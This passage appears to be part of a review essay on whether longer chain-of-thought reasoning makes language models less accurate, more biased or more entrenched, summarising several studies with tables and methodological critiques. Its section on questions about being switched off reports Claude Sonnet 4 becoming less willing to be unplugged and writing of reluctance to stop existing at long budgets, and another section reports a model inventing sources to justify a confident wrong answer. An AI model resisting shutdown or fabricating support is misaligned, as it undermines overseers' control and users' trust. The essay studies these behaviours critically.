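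With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right on the questions that contained irrelevant probabilities. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90, and its accuracy on the questions with code snippets fell to about 80. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70 per cent on its shortest natural answers to 30 per cent on its longest, but it didn't decline this way in the controlled setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the probability version. On the code version, it rose at higher reasoning settings, although o3's overall accuracy was lower.

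The controlled results are more convincing, because the natural ones have the same weakness as Muennighoff and colleagues' repeated attempts. A model that gets distracted by a probability will write more about it, so the distraction may cause the extra length instead of resulting from it. The controlled setup has a different weakness, which is that telling a model to "ultrathink" about two pieces of fruit might make it suspect a trick, as it might a person. But Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, so the instruction is probably not the whole explanation.

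The chains of thought give some idea of what went wrong. Models often got distracted by the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible for most maths problems because textbooks rarely include irrelevant numbers.

In these failures, longer reasoning led the model away from its first answer, whereas Mercier and Sperber describe people using reasoning to defend their first intuition. The model was nearly always right when it answered without reasoning. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has become more attached to its first answer.

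### Familiar problems and plausible causes

Models also went wrong when a trivial question resembled a famous one. The birthday paradox is the fact that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Gema and colleagues described a room of people with a 50.7 per cent chance of a shared birthday, and asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognized the paradox and began a complicated calculation instead of answering 1. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when they reasoned for longer.

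Adding distractors to these questions tended to make models more accurate, especially o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences hid the resemblance to the paradox. If so, the distractors that misled some models about the fruit helped here by keeping models from mistaking the question for the paradox. This is good evidence that o3's errors came from seeing a familiar puzzle in the question, rather than from irrelevant information.

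In another task, the models predicted the grades of 500 real students from facts about their lives, such as how long they studied, slept and exercised. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Sleep and stress predicted little in the data, even though it is easy to argue convincingly that tired, anxious students get bad grades.

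Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved, and several others showed no clear trend. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades, all the models made better predictions, and most of the harm from longer reasoning disappeared. The examples gave the models something to check their theories against, much as the picture did for people in the painting experiments who could still see it.

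Results were least consistent on "zebra puzzles", logic puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and what each person does. In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered as it reasoned more. OpenAI's o3 improved on the largest puzzles, which had no distracting clues, and showed no clear trend on most of the others. In the natural setup, longer answers were less accurate for every model that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail.

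Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they set the length of their own reasoning. But the models worked through the clues systematically in their short answers, while in their long ones they tested many arrangements and repeatedly questioned earlier steps. An early mistake could equally have caused the long answers, because the clues would then stop fitting together. The decline was weaker and more mixed in the controlled setup, which supports this explanation.

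Gema and colleagues found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. Accuracy also fell little on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues built their own questions because existing ones rarely revealed a drop in accuracy. Their results show that longer reasoning can make models less accurate, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

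### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models fifteen sets of questions about AI safety, including one on self-preservation. In a typical question from that set, they told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and had decided to unplug the current one, and asked whether the model was okay with that.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the willing answer 60 per cent of the time without reasoning, but only 47 per cent with the longest reasoning. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71 or 72. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about the matter. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about a reluctance to stop existing, usually adding that the reluctance might be simulated.

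If we treat 50 per cent as neutral, Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards neutral and slightly past it, while o3 moved further in the direction it already leaned. Only o3's change resembles polarization, and it was small. These percentages are shares of answers to many questions, so they don't measure how strongly a model favoured an option on any one question.

Gema and colleagues chose to discuss the self-preservation questions because they showed a clear trend. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy results, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose answers about self-preservation became consistently less desirable with longer reasoning. With so many combinations of models and questions, some trends would appear by chance, so this one needs testing on new questions. Developers should still test a model at the reasoning lengths its users will choose, because testing Claude Sonnet 4 only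 without reasoning would have missed the change.

### Biases under larger budgets

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning reduces well-known errors of judgment, as it might if a chain of thought worked like careful deliberation in people. The test used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases: anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself), framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it), availability and confirmation bias.

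The study used seven models from four families (Claude, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen) and made 12,350 calls to them. Each scenario had a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model chose an option on a numbered scale. If μ_C and μ_T are the average choices in the control and biased versions, and the scale has n options, the bias score is

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction that people typically do. On a scale with 11 options, a score of 0.1 means that the irrelevant detail moved the average choice by one option.

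Kraishan capped reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the reasoning models used. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

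No model averaged anywhere near 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 wrote about the same amount at every ceiling above zero, although the ceiling rose eightfold. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the ceiling was zero, and Kraishan left those zero-ceiling results out of the analysis. Because the ceilings were a poor measure of how much the models reasoned, Kraishan analysed the tokens each model used.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. Claude provides the best test, because the ceiling actually changed how much it reasoned. Its reported slope and t value imply a 95 per cent interval for the change in bias size from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.09 as reasoning went from zero to 620 tokens. The comparison models without reasoning in the other three families had average bias sizes between 0.24 and 0.29, so a fall of 0.03 would be modest. The experiment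 makes a large benefit unlikely over that range, but we can't infer from it what several thousand tokens would do for Claude.

Models with reasoning were also no less biased than comparable models without it. Their average bias was 0.03 higher across the four families, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Only anchoring consistently moved the models in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. The score for framing was −0.34, so the models reacted to the wording in the opposite way to people. Scores for confirmation bias were also negative in all seven models, averaging −0.14. However, each bias had only five scenarios, and the confirmation bias result could be due to which ones Kraishan happened to use. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that these models share the human form of the bias.

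Kraishan found that anchoring fell in all five scenarios when the prompt told models to restate every number before answering. The average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with longer reasoning, which did not reduce anchoring, but an effect that small could easily have gone undetected in the analysis of reasoning length.

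### Accepting the user's version of events

Most of the models in the experiments so far date from 2025, though DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen2.5 models are older. None is among the strongest models of October 2026, so the measured effect sizes may be out of date. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, but in a small version.

Researchers tested whether training a model to argue well would improve its moral judgment. The model wrote competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, such as *Les Misérables*, and judged which were best. The training then rewarded it for producing arguments like the winners. One version of the model received this reward only through its visible answers, while in another, which the researchers call "Unmasked", the training also acted directly on the chain of thought.

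Training made the first version more decisive. When the researchers swapped the order of the options in ambiguous moral questions, it reversed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the models accepted the way users framed their requests for advice. For example, a user might ask how to make her sister apologize for ruining a party, when it isn't clear that the sister did anything wrong. A model that suggests ways to get an apology without first questioning whether the sister was at fault has accepted the user's version of events.

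In the first trained version, the odds of accepting the framing were 1.48 times as high for each additional 100 words of thinking. For example, if the chance of acceptance were 7.5 per cent, it would be about 10.7 per cent with 100 more words. The original model and the Unmasked version showed no such relationship, with ratios of 0.98 and 0.99 respectively.

This is a correlation, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't control how long the models thought about each post. Posts with detailed, one-sided stories might lead to both longer thinking and more acceptance. The Unmasked version's results are also evidence against a simple effect of length. It thought longer than the first trained version and accepted the user's framing more often, but its longer chains were no more likely to end in acceptance than its shorter ones.

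The measure of acceptance is also uncertain. Each model judged its own answers, and the original model classified 5.2 per cent of its answers as accepting the framing. A larger version of Gemma 4 classified 54.3 per cent of the same answers that way. Both judges' ratings showed more acceptance after training, but they agreed poorly on individual answers, and the correlation with length depends on those individual ratings. A better test would randomly assign each post a short or long reasoning budget, check that the model used it, and have people judge whether the answer accepted the user's story.

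## Measurements of a model's confidence and beliefs as it reasons

A model that reasons for longer and still gives the same wrong answer may have become more sure of it, become less sure, or stayed equally sure. Counting right answers can't distinguish these cases. To find out whether reasoning strengthens a belief, researchers have to measure the belief at the start and end of the reasoning, as Tesser and Cowan did with students' ratings of strangers.

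He and colleagues do this with their Martingale Score, which builds on the rule that an unbiased thinker can't predict which way further thought will move her. They collect a model's beliefs on many questions, each as a probability from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief:

change = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

The score is the slope, β₁. If it is zero, a belief's starting point doesn't help predict how it will move. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues interpret as belief entrenchment. This table gives an invented example.

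| Question | Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

Each increase of 0.2 in the starting belief adds 0.04 to the change, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. All four beliefs have moved away from 0.5.

A positive slope doesn't guarantee that beliefs polarize around 0.5. If every change in the table were 0.06 lower, the slope would still be 0.2, but the belief about question C would have moved towards 0.5 and the belief about D would not have moved at all. A model that raised every belief by 0.1 would have a slope of zero, although its changes would be predictable. The intercept, β₀, distinguishes these cases. Beliefs polarize around 0.5 only if the line crosses zero there, which in this example requires β₀ to be −0.1.

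The score reflects how far each belief moves, unlike a count of polarized ratings. Random error in the starting beliefs also can't easily produce a positive slope, because a belief measured too high by chance will usually seem to fall afterwards, making the slope more negative.

### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events after the models' training data ended. The questions about values came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third kind, the models decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

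The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The table gives their scores when the researchers added no instructions about how to treat existing beliefs.

| Model | Forecasts, alone | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, alone | Opinions, debate | Reviews, alone | Reviews, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
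| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

These slopes are small, but they apply to a single step of reasoning, so the drift can build up. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 and the slope is 0.1, so its distance from 0.5 grows by a tenth at every step. After ten steps the distance is 0.1 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, and the belief is 0.76. With a slope of 0.037, the average for solitary reasoning about forecasts, the belief would reach 0.64. The average slope was 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper reviews.

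The researchers also tried telling the models to consider that they might be wrong, or to argue only for what they already believed. Counting these versions, solitary reasoning produced a positive slope in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and kind of question. The three exceptions all came from paper reviews in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. This is odd, because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. Telling models to think critically made little difference. The average score, including debates, was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

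DeepSeek R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models in an analysis of all the conditions. It is also the only one of the six trained specifically to reason at length before answering. This suggests that this kind of training may reduce entrenchment, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

Debate lowered the slope for five of the six models on forecasts and raised it for four of the six on paper reviews. Only three of the 18 debate slopes in the table differ significantly from zero, so these comparisons are uncertain. A copy of a model is also likely to make the same mistakes as the original, even when it has to argue the other side.

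On forecasts, the combinations with scores further from zero were less accurate. Combinations with a score of zero typically had a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50 per cent. Those with a score of 0.04 typically did worse than 0.25. This is a correlation between set-ups, although He and colleagues describe it as causal. Whatever makes a model entrench its beliefs could also make it forecast badly. They did not show the same link for paper reviews, and they suggest that conferences' decisions are too inconsistent to serve as right answers.

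Reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so entrenchment and improvement can occur together. This happened when the woman raised her forecast of rain from 60 to 80 per cent on a day when 85 would have been right. Nobody can check whether the opinions improved, and it isn't clear what a probability of 0.8 means for a claim about values that no event will settle.

### Whose belief the judge reports

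A second model, GPT-4o, read each chain of thought and gave a probability after every step. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including its belief before the first step. Some of the drift may therefore come from how GPT-4o responds to arguments, rather than from the model that wrote them.

GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so it could see how the reasoning ended, although it was told to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. Suppose the probability expressed in the reasoning really starts at 0.5 on every question, then ends at 0.8 on half of them and 0.2 on the rest. A judge influenced by the endings might put the starting probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The beliefs would then seem to move from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.4 to 0.2, which would look like entrenchment.

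He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This is good evidence that the ratings aren't specific to GPT-4o. But the people used the same procedure to rate the chains, so they could have made the same mistake. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove the problem.

### Overrating the experts' confidence

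Researchers can also increase a model's reasoning budget and measure whether it expresses more confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) did this with 300 statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC labels many of its statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed these labels and asked models to supply them.

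They scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and called a model overconfident if its average was above the experts' average. When they raised the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 per cent. On a similar task, judging how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6 to 35.6 per cent with a budget of 320 tokens.

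These percentages describe the model's view of the science, but a model that labels a statement "very high confidence" may be quite unsure whether that label is right. To measure calibration in the usual sense, the researchers would also have to ask the model how likely its label is to be correct.

The increase may not be polarization either. If a model first labels a statement "low" and then, after more reasoning, "medium", it has moved away from its initial view. A general shift towards higher labels would change the intercept in the Martingale regression but could leave the slope at zero. So Lacombe and colleagues found a predictable drift but didn't show that it depends on where the model started.

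The drift may also look different at other budgets. Accuracy fell and then recovered as the researchers raised the budget to 24,576 tokens, so comparing 0 with 384 tokens covers only a small part of that range.

### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

A model's willingness to answer is another sign of its confidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer from memory. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". (With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80 per cent of the questions, so the researchers left it out for those two.)

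Several of the models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, and accuracy did not consistently improve across the models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The increase was 12 points for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95 per cent were to questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting.

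The share of wrong answers is the share of questions a model attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts. For example, a model that attempts 20 out of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong has a share of 10%. If it reasons for longer, attempts 50 and gets 11 right, the share rises to 39%. The model is now confident enough to attempt 30 more questions, but it gets only one more right.

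Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on two other models, Grok-3 mini and a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. They gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because they declined to answer more often. In 93 per cent of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it switched to "I don't know".

Zhao and colleagues looked at gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought to see how it became willing to answer. Asked about an honour a researcher had received, it first suggested "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned the man's CV and an online list of past winners, although it had no access to either. Later it wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, but its answer was wrong. This resembles Lu's explanation that people polarize by mistaking their own inferences for facts they have learned, but it is a single example.

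They also found that the wrong final answer appeared proportionally earlier in longer chains. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through at the low setting and 17.2 per cent of the way through at the high one. Most of a long chain therefore came after the answer had appeared, and the answer often recurred alongside invented details. This doesn't mean that the model settled on an answer after fewer tokens, because 17.2 per cent of a chain eight times as long contains about three times as many tokens as 45.7 per cent of the shorter one.

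Many of these cases differ from the mere thought effect because the model had no initial answer to strengthen. At the low reasoning setting, it considered a few possibilities and gave up. With more reasoning, it found a candidate answer and then supported it. The nearest equivalent in people is forming an opinion about something they had no view on, then looking for reasons to keep it.

There is a mathematical reason why more reasoning often can't help with such questions. Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data. It can reason for as long as it likes, but everything it writes comes from the same trained model, which contains no information about the date. Zhao and colleagues use a standard result called Fano's inequality to set a lower limit on the chance of error:

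chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m,

where m is the number of equally likely answers and I is the amount of information the trained model contains about the right one. With 365 possible birthdays and I = 0, the limit is about 88 per cent. (A guess would actually be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.) The length of the reasoning doesn't appear in the formula.

The limit matters less for a problem such as whether 91 is prime, because the model already has the information it needs and can work out the answer by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect reasoning to help when a model has the relevant information but hasn't fully used it.

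### Reasoning after a strong first answer

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examines how a model's initial leaning affects the reasoning it then writes. The researchers tested three small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured the initial leaning from the probability the model assigned to each option before any reasoning. With two options, a model that puts 99 per cent on one has a strong leaning, while a 50-50 split means it has none.

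Mistral-7B was examined most closely, on questions that require common sense. When it strongly preferred an answer at the outset, its reasoning was shorter, concentrated on explaining that answer, and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support that answer. When the model was initially confident in a wrong answer, it was usually still wrong after reasoning.

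This is the pattern Mercier and Sperber describe in people, but the data are correlational, and a strong leaning may be justified, so staying with the answer is not enough to show that the reasoning itself was biased. Someone who is almost certain that Paris is the capital of France has little reason to discuss Lyon. An unbiased thinker who starts at 99 per cent should fall to 50 per cent or below at most 2 times in 100, because otherwise her final belief would average less than 99 per cent. If a model is wrong a third of the time when it starts out 99 per cent sure, its initial confidence was already a serious error, which the reasoning then failed to correct.

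Wan and colleagues also predicted that reasoning would help more if they gave the models the relevant facts, since the models would then rely less on their existing beliefs. They tested this with StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts to answer.

| Model | Gain from reasoning, no facts supplied | Gain from reasoning, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 points | 7.4 points |
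| Llama3-8B | 2.6 points | 5.7 points |
| OLMo2-7B | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

The prediction held for two of the three models. A simpler explanation for the result is that reasoning helps a model more when it has the facts to reason about. On algebra problems, where the question contains everything the model needs, reasoning raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points.

### The commitment model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism that could make a language model increasingly sure of a wrong answer. In their commitment model, the language model first samples a hypothesis; in practice, the first few words of its reasoning favour an answer. It then writes each new word based on that hypothesis and everything it has written so far, so it tends to produce text that agrees with the hypothesis. Finally, it reads the whole chain of reasoning and reports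 its confidence, which is higher the more consistent the chain is.

The chain supports the first hypothesis just as smoothly whether it is right or wrong. Confidence rises with length either way, but accuracy stays the same because it depends only on the first hypothesis. For example, if 60 per cent of first hypotheses are right and average confidence rises from 70 to 95 per cent, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 35. Hiremath and Hiremath compare this to people who find reasons for a judgment they have already made. They suggest that training can make the problem worse, because the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer confident ones.

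The model clearly explains how consistency could be mistaken for evidence, but it assumes that reasoning never changes whether an answer is right. Language models do sometimes correct themselves. For instance, Muennighoff and colleagues' language model found the third r in "raspberry" when they made it continue reasoning. Longer reasoning can also introduce errors. Gema and colleagues found that models that would have counted two pieces of fruit correctly got the count wrong after reasoning for longer.

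We can drop the assumption by adding two quantities. Let ε be the share of first hypotheses that are wrong, r the chance that reasoning corrects a wrong one, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after reasoning is then

(1 − ε)(1 − s) + εr.

The commitment model sets r and s to zero. Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment suggests that r is large. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, such as "If all A are B and all B are C, are all C A?" They told it how much to reason, then asked for its confidence in each answer. The table shows its accuracy, the reported gap, and the average confidence these imply.

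| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Write two or three sentences first | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Work step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Between the first instruction and the last, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by 3, so the gap between them halved. Reasoning must have corrected about 52 per cent of the wrong answers if it never turned a right answer wrong, and about 60 per cent if it turned one in ten right answers wrong. Confidence started so high that it had almost no room to rise, so these questions are a poor test of whether reasoning inflates it.

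Some errors did persist, as the model predicts. Llama answered "yes" to the question about A, B and C with complete confidence, whether it answered directly or wrote a few sentences first. (The right answer is no, just as not all animals are dogs even though all dogs are animals.) Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis midway, and say this partly explains why accuracy kept rising.

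These figures need considerable caution. Only 42 per cent of responses across the study were usable, and those may have come from different questions under each instruction. The last instruction also told the model to check its work, so it changed how the model reasoned as well as how much.

The paper's main evidence for calibration drift has a more basic problem, which is that the calibration errors seem too small to fit the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration error was reportedly 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a few sentences of reasoning, and 0.015 with the most reasoning. The measure sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average can't be smaller than the overall gap, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall gap but not in the average. Yet the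 overall gaps are between 0.245 and 0.493. The two sets of figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers, so the reported rise and fall in calibration error is not reliable evidence for the theory.

### Evidence against the model's answer

If reasoning generally made models hold on to their beliefs, models that reason should be worse at revising them when given contrary evidence. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) provide a test in *DERELAB*. They generated conversations about made-up things with names such as "Kitylu", so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. In a simplified version, a model reads that Kitylus normally glow and that an object is a Kitylu, and concludes that the object glows. It then reads that this object is an exception.

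The researchers looked at cases where the model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when the next piece of information supported that answer with its accuracy when the information overturned it. They called the difference the bias gap. Some conversations used general rules with exceptions, as in the example. Others used properties that pass down through a classification (all birds have feathers, so all owls do). The table gives the bias gap for some of the models.

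| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini (with reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Sadhu and colleagues found a statistically significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One of the 17, the gap of 0.01 for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, is too small to matter.

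The comparison between Qwen3-32B with thinking on and with thinking off is the most informative, because the underlying model is the same. Turning thinking on almost eliminated a large bias. This fits He and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek R1 entrenched its beliefs less than other models did. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' account of when reasoning helps, since the conversation contains everything needed to reach the right conclusion.

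But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap on rules with exceptions was as large as Qwen's was without thinking. When new information overturned its answer, it recognized 95 per cent of the time that the information weakened the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20 per cent of the time. Sadhu and colleagues say that models with this pattern recognize the change but still answer "yes". Some of GPT-5-mini's errors may instead have been answers of "unknown", which counted as wrong when the right answer was "no". In conversations where the right answer changed, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer only 2 per cent of the time.

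The bias gap also can't distinguish sticking with a previous answer from a general preference for "yes". A model that always said "yes" would be right whenever the information supported its answer and wrong whenever the information overturned it, which would give the largest possible gap. Comparing these cases with ones where the model had said "no" and the evidence pointed to "yes" would help distinguish the two. Small changes to the procedure also affect the gap. In the standard version, models said whether the conclusion still followed before they said whether the new information had weakened it. Reversing the two questions raised the gap from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B without thinking, and from about zero to 0.26 for one of the Gemma models.

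### Another model or a search engine

People solving the selection task do much better when somebody disagrees with them. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, used 10,112 questions about cause and effect to test whether disagreement also helps language models. In one example, talent and effort both help people get into elite institutions, and among those admitted, the more talented tend to work less hard. The question is whether talent affects effort. It doesn't have to, because people who got in without much talent must usually have worked hard.

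One model answered, and another looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, the first could defend its answer or change it, and the second could then reply. The models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

| Model | All questions, before debate | All questions, after debate | Counterfactual questions, before | Counterfactual questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
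| DeepSeek-R1 version | 78.0% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 89.4% | 71.5% | 80.4% |

The weaker model could have gained about 6 points just by adopting Qwen's answers. It gained more than 9, and Qwen improved as well, so the debate did more than spread the better model's answers. But these figures only compare answers before and after debate, so some of the improvement may come from spending more time on the question. A fair comparison would need results from each model reconsidering alone with the same number of extra tokens.

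Vamosi and Forkert also report that in early trials the models tended to overthink the questions and doubt their answers, the opposite of what we would expect from the commitment model. Because of these doubts, the instructions for the final experiment told the first model to be more self-confident.

Outside information can have a larger effect than debate. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy at labelling climate statements rose from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. But the IPCC publishes its reports online, with the confidence label in brackets after each statement, so the model may often have looked up the answer instead of working it out from evidence.

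Zhao and colleagues made a better comparison by varying how long GPT-5-mini reasoned about obscure factual questions, with and without a search tool. With the tool, longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut its wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without the tool, the model was no more accurate when it used nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Longer reasoning with the tool probably also allowed more searches, so the benefit may have come mostly from what the model found.
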